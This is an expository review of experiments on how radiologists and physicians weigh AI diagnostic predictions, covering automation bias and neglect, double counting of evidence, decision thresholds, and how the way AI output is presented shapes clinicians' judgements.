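The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. For each possible finding, they used a slider to give the probability that it was present. Unless they had ruled the finding out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Some readings came with the patient's clinical history, some with AI predictions, some with both and some with neither. The AI system was CheXpert, which Stanford researchers had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It estimated the probability of each finding from the image alone. Before they began, the radiologists studied 50 example cases with the AI's predictions.

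The experiment had three designs, each with a different weakness:

| Radiologists | Patients each | Comparison | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 | Different patients in each of the four conditions | Does not show how AI changed a radiologist's view of a given patient |
| 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart | Radiologists may remember patients |
| 35 | 50 | Every patient without AI, then with it | Mixes the effect of AI with that of a second look |

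The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. A finding counted as present if five chest specialists at Mount Sinai gave it an average probability above 50%. By this standard, the AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of a radiologist's reading with the AI's had an AUC of 0.88. But when Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of the other participants as the standard, the AI outperformed fewer than half of the radiologists.

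When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the gap between their stated probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. But their average error, the distance between the stated probability and the reference diagnosis, did not improve. It was 0.226 on a scale from 0 to 1 without AI or clinical history, and AI changed it by +0.003 (standard error 0.004). Clinical history reduced the error by 4%, so the radiologists could use extra information of another kind.

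The average effect of AI assistance combines gains and losses. AI predictions below 20% made radiologists more accurate, while predictions between 20% and 60% made them less accurate and led to more wrong decisions about follow-up. Predictions above 60% were too rare to give a clear result.

AI also helped radiologists who were unsure without it and harmed those who were confident that a finding was absent. This evidence is weaker because regression to the mean could produce some of the same pattern. A radiologist who correctly gives a healthy patient a 2% probability has almost no room to improve, so random variation in the second reading will look like harm. Grouping cases by the AI's prediction avoids this problem because the prediction doesn't change between readings.

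### The log-odds model and its two errors

Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologist's response with a formula similar to the ideal one given earlier, but with adjustable weights:

log-odds with AI = *b* × ln(LR) + *w* × log-odds from own reading.

The last term comes from the probability the radiologist states without AI. LR is the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction, *b* is the weight the radiologist gives it, and *w* is the weight on their own reading (the paper calls it *d*, which is unrelated to d′). The radiologist recommends follow-up if the total exceeds the logarithm of the cost ratio. In the model, this ratio is fixed, so AI can change the judged risk but not the action threshold.

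For an ideal radiologist, *b* and *w* are both 1, and LR is the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction given what the radiologist has already seen. A radiologist can depart from this ideal by using the wrong weights or the wrong likelihood ratio. Agarwal and colleagues define automation neglect as *b* < *w* and automation bias as *b* > *w*. Radiologists with signal dependence neglect use the wrong likelihood ratio because they treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both come from the same X-ray.

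If *w* is 1 and the radiologist uses the correct likelihood ratio, automation neglect cannot make decisions worse than they would be without the AI. Suppose the radiologist's own evidence falls short of the threshold, but the AI's prediction carries the total over it even at half weight. Full weight would carry the total further over, so an ideal radiologist would also change the call to positive. The same holds for changes to negative. A radiologist who underweights the AI therefore misses some useful changes but makes only changes that an ideal radiologist would also make. Some of these changes will turn out badly, but on average they help.

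There is no such protection with signal dependence neglect, because a radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading may move too far. Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of disease at 1 to 6 and calls a case positive above even odds. The AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 9 on its own, but only 3 once the radiologist's own reading is taken into account. Using 9 raises the odds to 9 to 6, so the radiologist calls the case positive. Using 3 gives the correct odds of 3 to 6, which are below the threshold.

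| How the reader uses the AI | Calculation | Probability of disease | Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1/6 | 14% | Negative |
| Ideally | 3 × 1/6 | 33% | Negative |
| At full weight, as if independent | 9 × 1/6 | 60% | Positive |
| At half weight, as if independent | √9 × 1/6 | 33% | Negative |

Halving the weight on a log-likelihood ratio means taking the square root of the likelihood ratio. In this case, that gives exactly the right answer because the underweighting cancels the double counting. Persuading this reader to trust the AI more, without explaining the overlap, would turn a correct negative call into a false positive.

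Giving an AI prediction less weight doesn't correct the error when a clinician adjusts the probability of disease in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist has noticed a cloudy area and puts the odds of disease at 4 to 5, or 44%. The AI's prediction is 30%, which is high for patients in general but low for patients with a visible cloudy area. Taken alone, the prediction might have a likelihood ratio of 2, but given what the radiologist has seen, the ratio is 1/2, so the probability should fall to 29%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent of their own reading and gives it half weight will instead raise the probability to 53% and switch from a correct negative call to a positive one.

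Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the two likelihood ratios pointed in opposite directions in 21.5% of readings, and that AI increased the radiologists' error by 0.043 in those cases. In another 53.8%, the AI's stand-alone likelihood ratio pointed the right way but was too strong, and error rose by 0.033. In the remaining 24.7%, it pointed the right way and was not too strong, and error fell by 0.111. Weighted by their frequency, these effects almost exactly cancel, which explains why AI had no average benefit. However, the fall of 0.111 may be partly regression to the mean, because the grouping depends on the same unaided readings used for comparison.

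### The weights that fit the radiologists' answers

Nobody can directly observe what a radiologist has seen in an image, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated the AI's likelihood ratio given the radiologist's reading. They trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, to predict the reference diagnosis from the AI's predictions and the radiologist's unaided probabilities. They then fitted the log-odds model to data from the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without AI. They used other radiologists' readings of the same case to reduce the influence of random error in one radiologist's answers.

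Three versions of the model differ in how radiologists use the AI's predictions. In the first, they treat the AI as evidence independent of their own reading. In the second, they allow for overlap between the two on the finding in question, and in the third, they also consider the AI's predictions for other findings. The first version fitted the radiologists' answers best by a wide margin, which indicates signal dependence neglect, the failure to account for that overlap. Its weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for the radiologist's own reading, so the radiologists also showed automation neglect, giving the AI too little weight relative to their own reading.

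With these weights, and ignoring a constant that the fitted model also includes, the reader in the table would put the probability of disease at about 27%, compared with 14% without AI and an ideal 33%. Radiologists are right to discount the part of the AI's stand-alone likelihood ratio that repeats what they already know, so a weight of 0.26 does not mean that they discard three-quarters of the useful information.

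Overlap alone would not justify such an uneven pair of weights if the AI is the better reader. In the earlier example, the clinician's d′ was 2, the AI's was 2.56 and their evidence had a correlation of 0.5. The ideal weights would then be 0.81 on the AI's stand-alone evidence and 0.48 on the clinician's, so an ideal clinician would discount their own evidence more than the AI's.

The size of the automation neglect depends on how the researchers treat the radiologists' stated probabilities:

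| Data | Weight on AI (*b*) | Weight on own reading (*w*) |
|---|---|---|
| Two main findings | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Two main findings, probabilities recalibrated | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Findings with AI predictions, pooled | 0.18 | 1.05 |
| Whether the X-ray is abnormal at all | 0.15 | 0.98 |

Recalibration replaces a radiologist's stated probability with how often the finding is present when radiologists state that probability. This matters because the radiologists overestimated risk. Their probabilities for the two main findings averaged 23%, but the specialists judged the findings present in only about 15% of cases. After recalibration, the weights on the radiologists' own reading and the AI's are almost equal, so there is little sign that radiologists favour their own, though they appear to underweight both.

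The evidence for double counting is more robust. After recalibration, the model in which clinicians treat the AI prediction and their own reading as independent evidence still fitted the data better than the alternatives, although its fit was much worse than before. It also fitted the pooled data best, but the three versions fitted about equally well for the overall judgement of normal or abnormal. Agarwal and colleagues had not preregistered this part of the analysis.

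Double counting also explains why intermediate AI predictions did harm. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their probabilities on average, whereas an ideal user would have lowered them. A prediction of 30% is twice the average patient's risk, so it looks like evidence of disease to a radiologist who treats it as new information. Automation neglect alone would have led radiologists to lower their probabilities by less than the ideal user.

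The weight of 0.87 on the radiologist's own reading also affects their calls, because multiplying log-odds by a number below 1 pulls every probability towards 50%. If the action threshold is below 50%, some patients just under it will move above it even when the AI contributes nothing. With a threshold of 33%, this affects only patients whose risk the radiologist puts between about 31% and 33%. With the 3% threshold for urgent cancer referral, the same weight would in effect lower the threshold to 1.8%. The experiment does not show that the weight would be the same at such low risks, since Agarwal and colleagues treated all probabilities below 5% as 5%.

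### The cost ratio

Because the radiologists gave both a probability and a recommendation, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate how bad each radiologist considered a false positive relative to a false negative, using a logistic regression like the one described earlier for action thresholds. The median ratio for the two main findings was 0.49, so a typical radiologist recommended follow-up when the risk exceeded 33%. The middle half of the ratios ranged from 0.27 to 1.26, which correspond to risk thresholds of 21% and 56%.

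The paper does not test whether AI changes this ratio. The regression combines recommendations made with and without AI and has no term for AI, so it assumes the same action threshold in both conditions. If seeing a prediction made radiologists more afraid of missing something, the estimates would not show it. The data are public, so researchers could test this by adding an AI term.

At the median cost ratio, the correct call in the worked example changes to follow-up, because the ideal odds of 1 to 2 are now just high enough. A reader with the fitted weights would still decide against it, underusing the AI and missing a patient who should have had follow-up.

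Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should read which cases, given how radiologists actually use AI. When the AI's prediction was below 20%, the AI alone was more accurate than radiologists who could see the prediction. When the prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better without it. The best policy therefore gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI. If missed findings were treated as serious enough, radiologists read about half of the airspace opacity cases, mostly without AI. If radiologists had weighed the predictions ideally, the best policy would have given many more cases to radiologists with AI. The researchers considered one finding at a time and assumed that radiologists would not change their behaviour once they knew which cases went to the AI alone.

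### Which radiologists benefit

An earlier analysis of 140 of the participants, covering 15 findings, estimated that AI raised sensitivity by 1.9 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the radiologist, while specificity changed by anywhere from a 4.0-point fall to a 3.1-point rise. Some radiologists therefore seem to have gained sensitivity but lost specificity, and others seem to have gained both. Most of the findings were rare, and if 4% of patients have a finding, a one-point fall in specificity adds as many errors as a 24-point rise in sensitivity removes.

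The same analysis found no reliable way to predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Years of experience, specialization in chest radiology, previous use of AI tools and accuracy without AI were not reliable predictors. The relationship between accuracy and benefit was not statistically significant when the analysts measured the two on separate cases. It had looked strong when they used the same cases for both, because a radiologist who misreads a case by chance will probably do better on it next time, with or without AI.

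Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, returned to this question with all 227 radiologists. He counted a reading as correct if the radiologist and the specialists were on the same side of 50%. He measured calibration as the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and the share of readings they got right. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right 90% of the time has a gap of five points. To avoid the regression problem, he predicted the benefit for each patient using traits calculated without that patient's readings.

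Average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more, but this association narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). It was clearer when Martin compared radiologists with similar calibration, among whom those one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 percentage points more from AI. Radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more than others of similar accuracy. People who know how often they are wrong may better recognize when to defer, but these associations do not show that calibration training would help.

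The calibration result is fragile. It was not significant in two of the three designs analyzed separately, in readings with clinical history, or with a more detailed measure of calibration. In a subsample of 140 radiologists, neither accuracy nor calibration was a significant predictor. The estimates were in the same direction in all these checks, so the smaller samples may have been too small to detect an effect.

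Martin's measure of accuracy also mixes how well radiologists discriminate between present and absent findings with their threshold for reporting them. Given the prevalences Agarwal and colleagues report, a reader who never reported any of the 15 findings would be right about 94% of the time, more often than the actual radiologists. A radiologist who discriminates well but reports findings readily may therefore score low, and accuracy may improve with AI only because radiologists raised their threshold.

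### The same evidence from a dipstick and from AI

The radiologists had to judge how much the AI's predictions were worth. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, removed that uncertainty by telling physicians exactly how accurate the output was. They recruited 372 Danish primary care physicians, from about a fifth of the country's clinics, and showed each of them six descriptions of young women who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians stated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and stated the probability again. The result came from a dipstick, a familiar urine test, for a randomly chosen half of the physicians, and from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's medical records and dipstick result for the rest.

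The dipstick and the AI both had a stated sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 60%, so a positive result from either had a likelihood ratio of 2 and a negative result a ratio of 1/3. An ideal physician would therefore have responded to both in the same way. But the physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 41% less after an AI result. About a third of the physicians given AI results barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those given dipstick results.

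Huang and colleagues fitted a log-odds model with separate weights for positive and negative results. For a patient whose risk the physician first puts at 50%, the fitted weights imply these revised estimates:

| Source of the result | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal response to either source | 67% | 25% |
| Dipstick | 68% | 23% |
| AI, all physicians | 65% | 35% |
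| AI, without those who mostly ignored it | 71% | 30% |

The physicians used the dipstick almost ideally. With AI, they responded nearly correctly to positive results but gave negative ones only about half the weight they deserved. They therefore lowered their threshold by roughly the right amount on flagged cases but raised it too little on unflagged ones. This is a milder version of the one-sided strategy in the earlier worked example, and it should lead to more treatment than the same information from a dipstick.

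In an experiment with hypothetical patients, 40% of physicians who had intended to prescribe antibiotics changed their minds after a negative dipstick result. The rate was 15 percentage points lower after a negative AI result (p = 0.037). Physicians were about equally likely to start prescribing after a positive result from either source. The overall prescribing rate was 31% higher after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick result, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Because the patients had no true diagnosis, the experiment could not measure changes in sensitivity or specificity.

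Huang and colleagues think the physicians failed to notice that negative AI results were more informative than positive ones. Medical training teaches that a negative result on this dipstick test helps rule out infection, but physicians have no such rule for a new AI tool. They point out that positive and negative AI results moved the physicians' log-odds by almost the same amount. Fear of missing an infection could produce a similar pattern, since it would also lead physicians to discount negative results. An AI tool with 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity could distinguish the two explanations, because its positive results would be more informative than its negative ones. Physicians who treat all results as equally informative would then underreact to positive results, whereas physicians who fear missing an infection would still underreact to negative ones.

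Written comments suggest why some physicians ignored the tool. Those who expressed general scepticism or complained that they could not see how it worked were less likely to use it, while those who mentioned its accuracy or its additional data were more likely to. No physician mentioned legal liability, but Huang and colleagues note that malpractice suits are practically absent in Denmark, so physicians elsewhere might respond differently.

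Huang and colleagues also used the experiment to estimate each physician's action threshold, which lies somewhere between the highest probability at which the physician withheld antibiotics and the lowest at which they prescribed them. They found no clear difference in thresholds between physicians who adopted the AI and those who did not, but they did not use the estimates to test whether AI output changes the threshold.

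In one model, AI could change the probability at which physicians prescribe without changing how they weigh the two kinds of error. The model assumes that physicians are unsure of their own probability estimates and guard against the worst case. If a missed infection is three times as bad as an unnecessary prescription, a physician who is sure of the estimate prescribes when the estimated probability of infection is above 25%. One who thinks the estimate could be wrong by 10 percentage points in either direction prescribes above 20%. If AI made the second physician more certain, that physician's threshold would rise towards 25%.

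### Counting the same evidence twice

After the first six cases, Huang and colleagues tested for double counting more directly than the radiology experiment could. Each physician judged three more patients, this time seeing an AI result and a dipstick result that always agreed. The researchers told some physicians that the AI had already used the dipstick result and told the rest that it had not. For the first group, the dipstick result added no new information, provided the AI had made full use of it.

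The physicians moved their estimates by about 21 percentage points in both groups, whether or not the AI had used the dipstick result. For one pair of test accuracies, positive results from both the dipstick and the AI should have multiplied the odds of infection by 6 if the results were independent, and by 3 if the AI had used the dipstick. The instructions stated this overlap, so the physicians' failure to adjust for it supports the finding that radiologists treat AI predictions as independent of their own reading.

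Double counting may also affect treatment. Huang and colleagues compared cases with the same symptoms in which physicians saw either a positive AI result alone or that result and the dipstick result the AI had already used. Physicians prescribed antibiotics in 8.5% of cases with the AI result alone, and the rate was 8.4 percentage points higher when they also saw the dipstick result. The comparison included only 130 decisions, and the cases with both results always came later, so practice or fatigue may have contributed to the difference.

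More than three-quarters of the physicians said it was important to see the dipstick result separately, although fewer than 30% thought they could interpret it better than the AI. Huang and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid counting the same evidence twice. An AI tool could combine all the evidence and hide the individual results, but this would make it less transparent. Or it could report only what the physician does not already know, but physicians would then need training to combine its output with their own assessment.

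## Thresholds on flagged and unflagged cases when the AI is wrong

The AI's influence on a clinician is easier to see when the AI is wrong, because the image and the AI then support different answers. When the AI is right, a clinician who agrees with it may have relied on the image, the AI or both. If a radiologist dismisses a harmless shadow when reading alone but recalls the patient when the AI flags it, the flag has lowered the radiologist's threshold. If the radiologist recalls a patient with a faint cancer when reading alone but not when the AI leaves the cancer unmarked, the radiologist may have seen it and demanded more evidence, or may have searched less and never looked at it.

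In the equal-variance model, the size of each shift follows from the change in error rates. On healthy cases that the AI wrongly flags, the threshold falls by

z(false positive rate with AI) − z(false positive rate without AI).

On diseased cases that the AI misses, it rises by

z(sensitivity without AI) − z(sensitivity with AI).

Both formulas need unaided readings of the same cases, and they assume that the clinician sees the same evidence with and without AI.

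Clinicians doing worse on cases the AI gets wrong does not prove automation bias. Even the ideal clinician in the earlier worked example catches only 46.1% of the cancers that the AI misses, compared with 84.1% unaided, and accepts this loss because results are better overall. To demonstrate automation bias, researchers have to show that clinicians moved their threshold further than the AI's accuracy justified.

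### A higher threshold or a shorter search

A clinician can apply a threshold only to something they have looked at. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, draws on a model by Wolfe and Van Wert that separates two decisions in visual search. One is when to stop looking, and the other is how much evidence to require before reporting a target. If *s* is the chance that the reader looks at the lesion, then

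sensitivity = *s* × Φ(d′/2 − threshold).

When a reader searches less, it can look as if they have raised their threshold. Suppose a reader with d′ = 2 and c = 0 starts to overlook a fifth of all suspicious areas, cancerous or not, when the AI raises no flag. Sensitivity falls from 84.1% to 67.3%, and the false positive rate falls from 15.9% to 12.7%. The usual formulas then give a c of 0.35 and a d′ of 1.59, although the reader judges the areas they look at as before. A real rise in the threshold would have left d′ at 2. A lower d′ on unflagged cases therefore suggests that the reader searched less, but small studies will rarely detect the drop.

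Both decisions change when targets become rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that Kunar describes, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Later studies found that people looking for rare targets made fewer eye movements and required more evidence before reporting one. An unflagged mammogram is less likely to show cancer than an average one, so a radiologist who trusts the AI might do both. The higher threshold can be a sensible use of the AI's information. The shorter search may also be sensible if it saves time for other patients, but the radiologist then provides no independent check on the areas they skip.

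### Missed cancers and false prompts on mammograms

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the English breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The full results appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with Lunit's software, which marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked regions on 14 of the 20 healthy mammograms.

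| Cases | Median result | Without AI | With AI | Implied change in threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers that the AI missed | Sensitivity | 71% | 39% | +0.83 |
| 14 healthy cases with false prompts | Specificity | 21% | 39% | +0.53 |

If the readers searched as thoroughly as before, their threshold on the missed cancers rose by 0.83. The ideal clinician in the worked example raises the threshold by more, 1.10, when a 90% accurate AI system raises no flag. The readers may therefore have responded reasonably given how accurate they thought the AI was. But in this test set, prompts appeared on 65% of the cancers and 70% of the healthy cases, so the readers could learn almost nothing from whether a case had a prompt.

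Readers recalled fewer of these healthy women with AI than without it, although we would expect false prompts to increase recalls. Their threshold therefore appears to have risen here too, possibly because the prompts came with scores, and a low score can be reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case with three prompts, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, and only two did with it. In a Swedish study of Lunit software, described below, the AI matched the specificity of an average screening radiologist at a cutoff of 40. By that standard, all three prompts on this mammogram were negative results.

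The readers may also have become more conservative between the two rounds for reasons unrelated to any particular prompt. This would explain both rows of the table, and the study cannot rule it out because everyone read without AI first. Healthy cases that the AI correctly left unmarked would be a useful comparison, but there were only six.

The eye tracking gives some support to the idea of a shorter search. On cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it (p = 0.03). On healthy cases with false prompts, fixations shortened slightly with AI, from 0.56 seconds to 0.54. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib and colleagues as attributing the undetected lesions to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses".

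However, the fixation rate fell by only about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. If reduced search explained the whole loss, readers must have failed to look at about 45% of the cancers they had previously detected. The lost fixations might have been the ones that would have landed on the cancers, but the fixation rate is averaged over the case, so it cannot show whether a reader looked at the cancer. A stricter threshold probably also contributed. Researchers could estimate the two contributions by counting how many missed cancers readers never fixated on and how many they looked at and then dismissed.

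Taib and colleagues suggest that vendors should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false prompts anyway. They add that this should not mean more prompts, since median reading time was 34 seconds for cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds for cases with none. For a given AI system these aims conflict, because a lower cutoff finds more cancers only by marking more regions. A lower cutoff also makes the absence of a prompt more reassuring. If the AI in the worked example used a cutoff that gave 95% sensitivity and 82% specificity, an ideal clinician would catch only about 34% of the cancers it missed, instead of 46%. Together they would miss fewer cancers (3.3% instead of 5.4%), but the clinician would look worse in a study that included only the cancers the AI missed.

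Other eye-tracking studies also find that AI changes where people look. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* describes an experiment by Gommers and colleagues in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms and spent more time on true lesions when they had AI. Their detection accuracy improved, but the experiment found no evidence of a change in average sensitivity or specificity. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* reports that the radiologists also looked at less of the breast overall with AI. In that paper's own pilot study of chest X-rays, readers looked at more of the lungs with AI, so prompts do not always narrow the search.

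Asking readers why they changed their minds is a cruder way to separate attention from trust. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they changed their BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They said they had overlooked a finding about as often as they said they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. People may not know why they changed an answer, but these replies suggest that AI affects both what readers see and how they judge it.

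### Positive calls that became negative

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) shows more clearly how a strict AI system affects the threshold on unflagged cases. Three Swedish breast radiologists shared the reading of 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Two of the three judged each mammogram separately, then discussed it if either had flagged it. They did this without AI and then, six weeks later, with Lunit's software at the cutoff of 40. The software alone had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%, so it missed 118 cancers but raised only 15 false flags.

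With AI, the radiologists' sensitivity after discussion fell from 81% to 75%, and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. These rates imply that the radiologists discriminated better (d′ rose from 1.33 to 1.75) but also became more conservative (c rose from −0.22 to 0.20). They found 23 fewer cancers and recalled 71 fewer healthy women.

Across the two reading positions, readers changed 168 calls from positive to negative and only six from negative to positive. Of the 168, 57 concerned women with cancer. Random variation between sessions would have produced a more even split between the two directions.

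Most of these were borderline cases. When the first reader had given a mammogram BI-RADS category 3, the lowest category they treated as positive, they changed the call to negative 30% of the time. For categories 4 and 5, they did so in only two of 106 cases. A higher threshold would have this effect because it removes the positive calls with the least evidence. But the average reading time also fell from 21 to 13 seconds, and readers searching faster might overlook the same faint signs. Without eye tracking, it is unclear how much each contributed.

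The radiologists' unaided threshold was also unusually low. When the original screening radiologists had read the same mammograms years earlier, among thousands of ordinary ones, their sensitivity was 61% and their specificity was 98%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually noticed how many cancers there were and became more willing to recall patients. AI calibrated for ordinary screening then moved their threshold back towards its own. The loss of sensitivity may therefore be partly a correction of a threshold that was so low only because of the experiment.

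### Altered categories and heatmaps

Some experiments make the AI wrong on purpose, so that its errors do not depend on how hard the case is. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study from the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read first without AI, then with the AI's suggested category, and finally with the category and a heatmap. The researchers changed the AI's category by one step in 30% of cases without telling the radiologists. The radiologists saw the AI's answer before deciding in half of the altered cases and after deciding in the other half.

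| Decisions that followed the altered category | AI category only | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown before the radiologist's decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| AI shown after the radiologist's decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The least experienced radiologists followed the altered category in 41.7% of the cases where they saw it first, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced. Each group had only two radiologists, so this difference may reflect individual habits.

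These figures do not measure a threshold. A change from category 4 to 5 rates a mammogram as more suspicious but would not normally alter the decision to investigate, whereas a change from 2 to 3 or from 3 to 4 might. The published rates also combine upward and downward changes, so they cannot show whether radiologists were more easily alarmed or reassured. Separate rates for each direction would be a good test of conditional thresholds. Some of the agreement in the first row would have happened without AI, because radiologists often disagree by one category.

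The heatmaps seem to have helped, but the experiment may overstate how much. Radiologists saw them only in the last phase, after reading 200 cases with an AI system that was often wrong. The raw counts correspond to an odds ratio of about 0.38 when the AI came first, while the researchers' adjusted odds ratio was 0.56, a smaller reduction. The AI's errors were also artificial. If the heatmap still came from the unaltered model, it would have shown the evidence for the correct category, which could have revealed that the altered category was wrong. When a real AI system mistakes normal tissue for cancer, its heatmap highlights that tissue.

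Pesapane, who led the Milan study, warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap shows where the AI found something but not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing. He advises residents to form their own reading before opening the AI output. His experiment gives only weak support for this advice, since the radiologists followed altered categories almost as often when they had decided first.

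An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found much larger effects. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps include the benefit of correct suggestions as well as the harm of wrong ones, so they are larger than the harm alone.

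Radiologists do not always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists acted as second readers after either an AI system or a human colleague. The odds that they overturned a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. They may have been more sceptical of the AI, or its mistakes may have been easier to recognize. Researchers would need to present the same wrong opinion as coming from an AI system in some cases and from a human in others to tell these explanations apart.

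### Reading the image before seeing the prompts

Most experiments on how to present AI output use people without medical training, because researchers can test them on hundreds of images. Kunar trained students to recognize a few cancers and asked them to search 1,000 mammograms per condition, 10% of which contained a cancer. A red box marked the cancer correctly in 60% of the cancer images and marked the wrong place in another 20%. The remaining 20% had no box. Boxes also appeared on a quarter of the healthy images.

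In one experiment, 20 students saw the boxes either immediately or after giving a first answer. They missed 29% of cancers when the boxes appeared immediately and 21% when they answered first, with no clear difference in false alarms. Nearly all of the improvement came from images where the box was in the wrong place. When the box was in the right place, students missed 11% of cancers if they answered first and 6% if they saw the box immediately.

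Kunar found no overall difference in d′ between the two conditions, but c was lower when students answered first (p = 0.05), mainly on images with misplaced boxes (p = 0.001). She suggests that students trusted the box and assumed it had found something they had missed. Their second answers took only about half a second, so they were not searching again. But greater trust in the boxes should also have led to more false alarms on healthy images with boxes, and it did not. A more likely explanation is that students had already found the cancer before a misplaced box could distract them, in which case answering first did not change how much evidence they required. Students only had to say whether a cancer was present, so the experiment cannot show whether they had found the right spot.

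Another 19 students could choose whether to see the boxes after their first answer, and did so in only 34% of trials. Students made more misses with optional boxes than with automatic ones (32% versus 26%) but fewer false alarms (17% versus 30%). These averages imply that optional boxes made students more conservative (c = 0.24, versus −0.06 with automatic boxes). But when Kunar calculated c separately for each student and type of prompt, optional boxes appeared to make students more liberal. Because the direction of the shift depends on how the trials are combined, the error rates are safer to rely on.

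Reading an image before seeing the AI's output also differs slightly from reading without AI. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of the image in their first search if they knew that prompts would follow, possibly because they relied on the prompts to catch what they missed. A hospital that records an initial reading therefore cannot assume that it shows what the radiologist would have found without AI.

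The best evidence on how answering before seeing the AI's output affects clinicians is still the veterinary study by Fogliato and colleagues. Radiologists who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, though the order made little difference for findings that were critical or life-threatening to the animal. Those who answered first were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, so committing to their own answer may have removed another chance to correct it.

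### Wording, explanations and stated accuracy

A box on an image draws attention to one place and suggests that a cancer is present. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, removed the first effect by showing a written message beside the mammogram instead of a box. The 152 students who took part each judged 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The AI gave a positive result for two-thirds of the cancers and one-third of the healthy images, so a positive result doubled the odds of cancer and a negative one halved them.

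A positive result produced the message "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". A negative result produced no message in half of the experiments, and "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" in the other half. Students required more evidence after a negative result than after a positive one. This difference in c was large, accounting for 54% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. d′ did not differ significantly overall between positive and negative results. Conditional thresholds should produce this pattern.

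The wording changed the distance between the two thresholds but not their average. The thresholds were further apart when messages said "present" rather than "likely", and when every image had a message rather than only the suspicious ones. Adding messages to negative images would not affect an ideal user, because a missing message conveys the same result as "Cancer Absent". Students missed more cancers when negative results came with a message. They missed the fewest when the AI displayed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the others. False alarms did not differ significantly between the four designs.

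The experiments had no group without AI, so they cannot show which threshold moved. Students may also have searched differently depending on the message, because one who reads "Cancer Absent" might stop looking sooner. When the AI displayed "Cancer Likely" for positive results and nothing for negative ones, students missed more cancers with the message than without it, which remains unexplained.

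Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared several interface designs using c and d′ directly. They recruited 290 participants online to solve word puzzles, deciding whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no AI, and the others had help from a system that was right 70% of the time. The average c without AI was about 1.16, which is very conservative.

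| Help from the AI | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tools to explore the evidence, without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

The designs had no significant overall effect on d′. Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias because it did not show up in measures of accuracy. The lower threshold was not necessarily harmful. If half of the puzzles contained the theme and misses and false alarms mattered equally, the best c would be 0, and the recommendations moved people in the right direction.

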